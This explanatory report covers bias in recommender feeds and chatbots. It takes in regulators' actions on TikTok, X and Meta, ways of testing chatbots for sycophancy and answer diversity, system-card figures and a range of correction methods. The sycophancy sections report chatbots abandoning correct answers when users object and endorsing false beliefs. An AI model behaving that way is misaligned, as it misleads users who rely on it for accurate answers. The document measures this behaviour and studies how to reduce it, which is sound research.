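Withholding a safeguard from some users gives a company the best evidence of whether it works, but leaves those users without its protection during the test. According to an internal review that Martin describes, TikTok had a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

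After preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design in February 2026, the European Commission asked for changes that included adapting the recommender. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a finding in July against Instagram and Facebook over design features that included personalised recommendations. The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted remedies from X the following July. A proposed law, the KIDS Act, would go further than assessment by forbidding platforms to recommend content to children based on engagement signals alone.

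### Testing chatbots for sycophancy

Chatbots are easier to test than feeds because anyone can ask the same question many times in new conversations. In the simplest tests, the tester asks a question with a known answer, objects to the chatbot's response, and records whether the chatbot changes its answer.

*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested whether three chatbots from 2024 would change their answers to mathematics and medical questions when a user objected. The objections ranged from a plain contradiction to a made-up citation. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. Most of the changes were therefore improvements, although a chatbot that gives way whenever someone objects has not really corrected itself.

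The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, then abandons 15 of those answers under pressure. Its rate of harmful change is 15% of all questions but 25% of the questions it first answered correctly. A chatbot that starts with fewer right answers can look better on the first measure because it has fewer to abandon. One that never changes its answers gets a perfect score on both measures, so a good test also includes objections that are correct.

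Personal advice has no answer key, so testers usually compare the chatbot with people, as Cheng and colleagues did. The chatbot's score is the rate at which it endorses what a person has done, minus the rate at which human advisers do. The score therefore depends on which humans are chosen. Using a forum known for harsh verdicts would make any chatbot look more sycophantic.

A chatbot may also resist one objection but give way after several. A test with a single objection can't distinguish a model that gives way on the second turn from one that gives way on the fifth. SYCON-Bench (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) applies continued pressure and records the turn at which the model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides.

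### Testing chatbots for diversity

NoveltyBench (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can give different answers to the same prompt. It contains 1,100 open-ended prompts, most of them from real users, and the tester collects ten answers to each. A classifier trained on human judgements groups answers that are the same for practical purposes, and the basic score is the number of groups. For example, if a model gives ten metaphors for time and each compares it to a river, a thief or a glacier, with all three appearing, the model scores 3.

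A model could get a high score by writing nonsense, so a second score takes quality into account:

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. The number $p$, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user who has read one answer will ask for another. A model that gives ten answers, each with a quality of 1, scores 1 if all ten differ, 0.22 if all ten are the same, and 0.50 if only the first, second and fifth are new.

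Neither score fully accounts for how evenly answers are spread across groups. A model that produces "river" nine times and "thief" once has two groups, the same as a model that produces each five times, but most people who asked the first model would get the same metaphor.

### System cards and release decisions

AI companies publish many of their test results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 compares sycophancy in the new main model and the most recent version of GPT-4o. On a fixed set of conversations, the new model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In a sample of live answers, sycophancy was 69% less common in the new model's answers to free users and 75% less common in its answers to paying users.

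Those live figures are a useful check on the fixed test, but they are relative. A fall of 69% would leave 3.1% of answers sycophantic if GPT-4o had started at 10%, and 0.3% if it had started at 1%. The card did not give the starting rate or a comparable score for output diversity.

Despite OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o incident, the GPT-5 system card did not include a sycophancy score that would block a release. The company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework did set such limits for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, tying release to safeguards against them. A bad sycophancy result could still have delayed a model, but that was left to the company's judgement, and outsiders had no published standard to hold it to.

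### Slow change, artificial users and hidden groups

A short test can miss effects that persist after an algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on changed people's political views, but switching it off didn't change them back. In a passage reproduced by Blätter, they say this is because people had followed accounts the algorithm promoted, including those of conservative activists, and kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. An auditor who turned the algorithm off and found little change in attitudes might wrongly conclude that it had never had any effect. These lasting follows also weaken any audit that uses the chronological feed as its baseline, because the longer someone has used the platform, the more its recommendations have shaped whom they follow.

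Morosini and colleagues' test accounts avoided that problem because they were new, but X may rely more on a person's profile when it has little history to go on. The researchers also told GPT-4o to like, follow or open something at least once every five posts, and people who mostly scroll would send the algorithm weaker signals. Differences between accounts that behave alike are still good evidence that X treats them differently, but the differences may not be the same size for ordinary users.

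Averages can hide opposite effects. In the table above, posts from widely followed authors rose by only 3% overall, but they fell by 11% for left-leaning accounts and rose by 38% for right-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the age, gender or location that an account presented to X. Averaged over all personas, two of the 18 effects they tested were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they tested each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the effects differed in direction. With 20 accounts in each group, the researchers could conclude that X responded to these details, but they could not reliably identify which personas it treated worse.

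A chatbot test may miss harm to a small group of users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the users at risk made up as little as 2% of the total. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with such users, and a chatbot that failed all ten could still pass 98% of the test. Sampling more heavily from people at risk would expose the fault, but the tester would first have to suspect who those people are.

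## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Developers can correct for biased feedback when they collect data, when they train the model or when they produce its output. Most published tests use old logs, which favour popular items, so the few live tests deserve extra weight. In those tests, giving less popular items more exposure reduced engagement only slightly. There is much less evidence on corrections for chatbots.

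### Showing uncertain items on purpose

*Exploration* means showing users some items whose appeal is uncertain, to collect feedback on them. The simplest form is inserting random items, which Kuaishou tried for two weeks to create the KuaiRand data and has since made permanent. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender in which one part learns from the ordinary log, and a second part learns from the random videos and produces the final scores. Because random data is scarce, the second part builds on what the first has learned, and training pulls it towards the first wherever the first predicts better.

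In a live test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, this system raised the number of daily users by 0.069% and the number of interests people engaged with by 0.097%. Watch time did not clearly change. The results don't separate the losses caused by showing random videos from the new model's gains.

Most services explore more selectively. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how Pinterest adds a bonus to an item's score that shrinks as more people see the item:

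$$\text{bonus} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+bn}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the service has shown the item, and the developers choose $a$ and $b$. If $b$ is 0.01, an item shown 300 times gets half the bonus of a new one.

Ordinary A/B tests tend to undervalue exploration because both groups share a catalogue. If exploration in one group turns up a good video, the recommender can offer it to the other group too, so both benefit even though only one explored. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on a large short-video platform by dividing the videos between the groups as well as the users. One group's recommender reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots. Over the next three months, about 50% more videos in this group passed each of three thresholds (10,000,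 1 million and 10 million positive reactions) than in the group without exploration.

In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that a larger pool of successful videos makes users more satisfied. That is plausible, but losing established videos may lower satisfaction more than gaining new ones raises it.

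The short-term loss from exploring new items can be small. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that a test exploring a large pool of new videos reduced overall engagement by 0.05%. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that gains in retention at Pinterest eventually outweighed the short-term loss. They showed one group of users only items created before the test began. The other group also got new items but lost an equal number of items at random, so a larger catalogue couldn't explain the difference. The benefit of new items, measured in successful sessions, was 24% larger in North America in 2025 than in 2024, and 49% larger elsewhere.

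Much of Pinterest's progress came from correcting the model's predictions, which reduced the need for a bonus. For example, the developers randomly hid items' past engagement during training so the model would rely more on the items' content. On one part of the site, better inputs to the ranking model raised engagement with little-explored items by 18.5%, compared with 3.1% for the simple bonus. The comparison is rough because these figures are sums of results from separate launches.

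### Weighting reactions by the chance of exposure

*Propensity weighting* leaves exposure alone and changes how much each logged reaction counts. Suppose a user would click on an item if they saw it, and the chance that they see it is $p$. The log records the click with probability $p$. If each recorded click counts as $1/p$ clicks, its average contribution is $p \times 1/p = 1$, the same as if the user had been certain to see the item. For $n$ users, the estimated share who would click is

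$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{logged clicks}}\frac{1}{p}$$

In the running example, 900 of 1,000 users saw item A and 90 clicked, while 100 saw item B and 10 clicked. If the service chose the viewers at random, A's clicks count as 90/0.9 = 100 and B's as 10/0.1 = 100. Both items get the correct estimate of 10%.

The estimate is right on average but becomes unstable when $p$ is small. The table shows its typical error (one standard deviation) for an item that 100 of the 1,000 users would click.

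| Chance of seeing the item | Weight of each click | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |

If each of the 100 potential clickers has a 1% chance of seeing the item, there is a 37% chance that none of them sees it, which gives an estimate of zero. There is a 26% chance that two or more see it, which gives an estimate of at least 20%. Capping the weights reduces these swings but brings back some of the bias. Weighting can't correct the estimate for an item that had no chance of being shown.

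The service must also know each item's chance of being shown. If it assumes that B's chance was 5% when it was 10%, it will estimate B's appeal at 20%. Such errors may explain the method's uneven record. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models on items shown to people at random, measuring how often a model ranked an item a person liked above one they disliked. Weighting raised the figure from 66.5% to 67.4% on a small shopping data set, hardly changed it on Yahoo! R3 and lowered it from 56.2% to 54.2% on KuaiRand. Because the test items were random, a bias towards popular items in the test can't explain the poor result.

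Developers can also remove the data that causes the bias. Removing repeated headlines from the *Nikkei* log was a crude version of this, and it eliminated nearly all the model's exactly correct predictions. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method. It estimates how removing each training example would change a chosen measure of bias, then adjusts the model in one step to approximate retraining without the examples that increase that bias most. The paper reports fairer recommendations with little loss of accuracy. Because the method optimizes the chosen measure, any flaw in the measure will carry over to the model.

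### Accounting for popularity during training

*Logit adjustment* adds a popularity term to each item's score during training and drops it when the service makes recommendations. The term is $\gamma \log q$, where $q$ is the item's share of all clicks and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\gamma = 1$, the term accounts for the full 9-to-1 gap between A and B, so the model learns equal scores for them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the term accounts for a gap of 3 to 1, and the model learns the remaining 3 to 1. The method would correct A just as strongly if people really liked it nine times as much as B, because the clicks don't show why A is ahead.

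*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (Pembek, Klenitskiy and colleagues, 2026) combines this term with another change in a method called PR-entmax. Standard training lowers the score of every item except the one the person chose, even items that person would never consider. PR-entmax lowers only the scores of plausible alternatives, and popular items count as plausible more easily.

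The table gives results for GRU4Rec, a neural recommender. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a person's next choice is near the top of their list of ten recommendations. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one person's list.

| | Standard: accuracy, coverage | Logit adjustment: accuracy, coverage | PR-entmax: accuracy, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.054, 46% | 0.054, 56% | 0.062, 62% |
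| Tmall (shopping) | 0.216, 38% | 0.212, 49% | 0.291, 53% |
| Yambda (music) | 0.056, 15% | 0.055, 63% | 0.086, 74% |
| Yoochoose (shopping) | 0.199, 73% | 0.192, 83% | 0.197, 88% |
| Zvuk (music) | 0.163, 5% | 0.161, 19% | 0.224, 19% |

Logit adjustment reduced accuracy by up to 4%. PR-entmax improved accuracy on four of the five data sets, but the popularity term probably wasn't the reason. When Pembek and colleagues left that term out of a second recommender, SASRec, accuracy stayed the same or rose. Ignoring implausible rivals improved accuracy by more than the popularity correction reduced it. Training took about 20% longer on the large Zvuk data set.

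### Correcting recommenders that write titles

Fine-tuned language models need a different remedy, because DPO can sharpen the skew in a log. In SPRec, Gao and colleagues alternate supervised fine-tuning with DPO, using the model's own latest recommendations as the losers. If $\pi_t$ is the current model and $p$ is each item's share of people's choices, the earlier formula for DPO becomes

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

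The correction lowers the share of an item that the model recommends more often than people choose it. With β = 1, the next model matches people's choices exactly, but a smaller β overshoots. Suppose people choose A 60% of the time and the model recommends it 80% of the time. At β = 0.5, A's share would fall to 36% after one full round and return to 80% after the next. Real training stops well short of a full round, and the supervised step pulls the model back towards the log. Without that step, the three most recommended films on MovieLens made up only 8% of recommendations, but the hit rate halved.

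The table compares random losers with the model's own recommendations. A hit means the person's actual next choice was in the model's top five.

| | MovieLens | Goodreads | Amazon CDs | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three items' share, random losers | 22.2% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| Top three items' share, SPRec | 15.1% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| Different titles per 100 requests, random losers | 22 | 14 | 36 | 29 |
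| Different titles per 100 requests, SPRec | 28 | 21 | 39 | 29 |
| Hit rate, random losers | 2.9% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Hit rate, SPRec | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 9.1% |

SPRec clearly reduced concentration on three of the four data sets. Its effect on accuracy is uncertain because each test had only about 1,000 cases and the largest differences were about ten correct recommendations. The method also has to generate new recommendations before each round of training.

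Gao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning*, change the supervised step. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the next word of the title the person chose, whereas their method sets a target for every possible next word. For example, if films beginning "Back to the" account for 60% of the interactions with films beginning "Back to", the model should continue "Back to" with "the" 60% of the time. The method can then adjust the targets to each person's tastes. Matching the logged interactions can prevent amplification, but it reproduces any skew that came from unequal exposure.

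### Penalising agreement in chatbots

Giving a biased signal less weight limits the damage, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed, but it also discards useful information in the signal. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the reward that would stop tuning from increasing sycophancy. Among models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, they found the one closest to the ordinary tuned model.

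The solution is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief. Tuning multiplies the total weight of agreeing answers by $m_1$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and the weight of corrections by $m_0$, the same average over corrections. The penalty has to cancel the difference:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

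If tuning already favours answers that correct the user, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty returns the share of answers that agree with the user to its level before tuning. Among both agreeing and correcting answers, better-written ones still become more common relative to worse ones.

An example from the section on rater bias shows why the formula doesn't use average scores. Every agreeing answer scored 1, while 95% of corrections scored 0 and 5% scored 3. At β = 1, tuning raised agreement from 40% to 48%. A penalty of 0.33 on agreeing answers brings it back to 40%. Subtracting the 0.85 gap between the average scores instead would lower it to 28%.

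The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what a model already has. It also requires a detector that can recognise both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model in training may learn wording that the detector misses. If the detector labels true beliefs as false, the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

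Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is the smallest possible under their assumptions. They did not train a chatbot with it, so they have not shown that it keeps more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who found less sycophancy when they subtracted a similar penalty in choosing the best of several answers.

### Keeping a chatbot's answers varied

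DPO normally trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose the pairs differently:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers with scores close to the highest form a good group, and those with scores close to the lowest form a bad group.
3. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the winner, and the most typical answer in the bad group becomes the loser.
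4. Ordinary DPO trains on these pairs.

In one test, a Llama model invented a person's name, birthplace and job. Before training with the new method, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method made the invented people up to 45.6% more diverse than ordinary DPO did. For stories, the increase was 74.6%, with similar quality ratings. Inventing people is an easy case, since almost any name is acceptable. On harder tasks, the method depends on the reward model, because it never uses an original answer as a preferred example in training if the reward model scores that answer badly.

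A user can also get more variety without retraining the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose work on typicality bias was discussed earlier, propose asking the model for several answers and the probability of each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, so a user could ask for five jokes with their probabilities to get a wider range. The model then has to write more text, someone has to choose among the answers, and the stated probabilities may not match how often the model would give each one.

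### Re-ranking the finished list

A recommender can keep its model and change only the final list. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) proposes *calibrated popularity*, which matches each list to the mix of popular, middling and obscure items in the person's history. If 20% of someone's past choices were popular, 40% middling and 40% obscure, a perfectly calibrated list of ten would have two, four and four. The software balances this match against the model's estimate of each item's relevance.

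Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a test of this method that ran for several months on a film streaming platform. People watched more diverse films, and the method did not reduce the share of recommendations they clicked. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of such methods, found no other field test.

Schirmer and colleagues make a similar correction inside the model, without retraining it. They find a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to popularity, then shift the activity along that direction by a different amount for each user. On several data sets, this brought recommendations closer to users' past mix of popular and obscure items without reducing recommendation quality.

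### Does diversity cost accuracy?

The answer depends partly on how developers measure accuracy. *ConAlign* makes an unusually direct comparison using the radio ratings in Yahoo! R3. The table shows how often each version ranked a song the listener liked above one they disliked.

| | Songs people chose to rate | Random songs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on chosen songs only | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Final scores learned from random songs | 62.9% | 68.3% |
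| The same, with the pull towards the ordinary model | 65.4% | 68.4% |

The corrected versions had an advantage in the second column because they had trained on other ratings of random songs. Even so, a developer who saw only the first column would conclude that the correction made the model worse.

Live tests avoid much of this problem, and they have mostly found that corrections do little or no harm, as with Zalando's correction for position bias. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports a live test of a new method for finding candidate videos. Exposure rose by 279% for videos with fewer than 5,000 views and fell by 2% for those with more than 100,000. Likes, shares and similar reactions rose by 0.08%. The new method may also have found better matches, so the rise in reactions doesn't show that promoting little-watched videos is harmless in itself.

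Better matching of items to users can reduce popularity bias without an explicit correction, as it did at Netflix. In a live test at a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalised recommendations were less concentrated on popular articles than the control group's. The bias was strongest for the least active readers, about whom the site had the least data.

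These results probably understate how much accuracy and engagement recommenders lose by adding diversity. Companies have little reason to publish failures, and Pinterest launched only changes that met strict limits on lost engagement. Any correction pushed far enough will replace items people want with items they don't. On Zvuk, every correction Pembek and colleagues tested, except their own, lost accuracy as it recommended less popular music. A poorly tuned recommender can often improve both accuracy and diversity, but a well-tuned one is more likely to have to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

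### Do users benefit from a lower popularity score?

Suppose hits make up 80% of one listener's favourite songs and 20% of another's, and a recommender gives both of them 60% hits. If the service cuts this to 40% for everyone, its average popularity score improves. The gap between recommendations and taste shrinks from 40 points to 20 for the second listener but grows from 20 to 40 for the first, so the average match is no better than before.

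Schirmer and colleagues argue for measuring how well recommendations fit each person's taste for popular items. They point out that an existing measure of this fit can give the same score to a list that is too popular and one that is too obscure. Averages can also mislead, since someone who likes both hits and obscure songs may get only moderately popular ones.

Even a better match may not make people noticeably more satisfied. *Calibrated Recommendations* describes a music study by Ungruh and colleagues in which changing the popularity of the recommendations affected what participants chose but had no significant effect on their satisfaction. Longer experiments such as Su and colleagues' may show benefits that don't appear in a single session.

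Creators can benefit even if listeners notice no difference. At Pinterest, the number of content providers with more than a set share of engagement rose by 99% in a year. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the corrections.

Matching recommendations to people's histories also assumes that those histories show what they like. If a service has played someone mostly hits, calibration will lead it to recommend more hits. The service would have to play that person some less popular songs to find out whether they prefer them.
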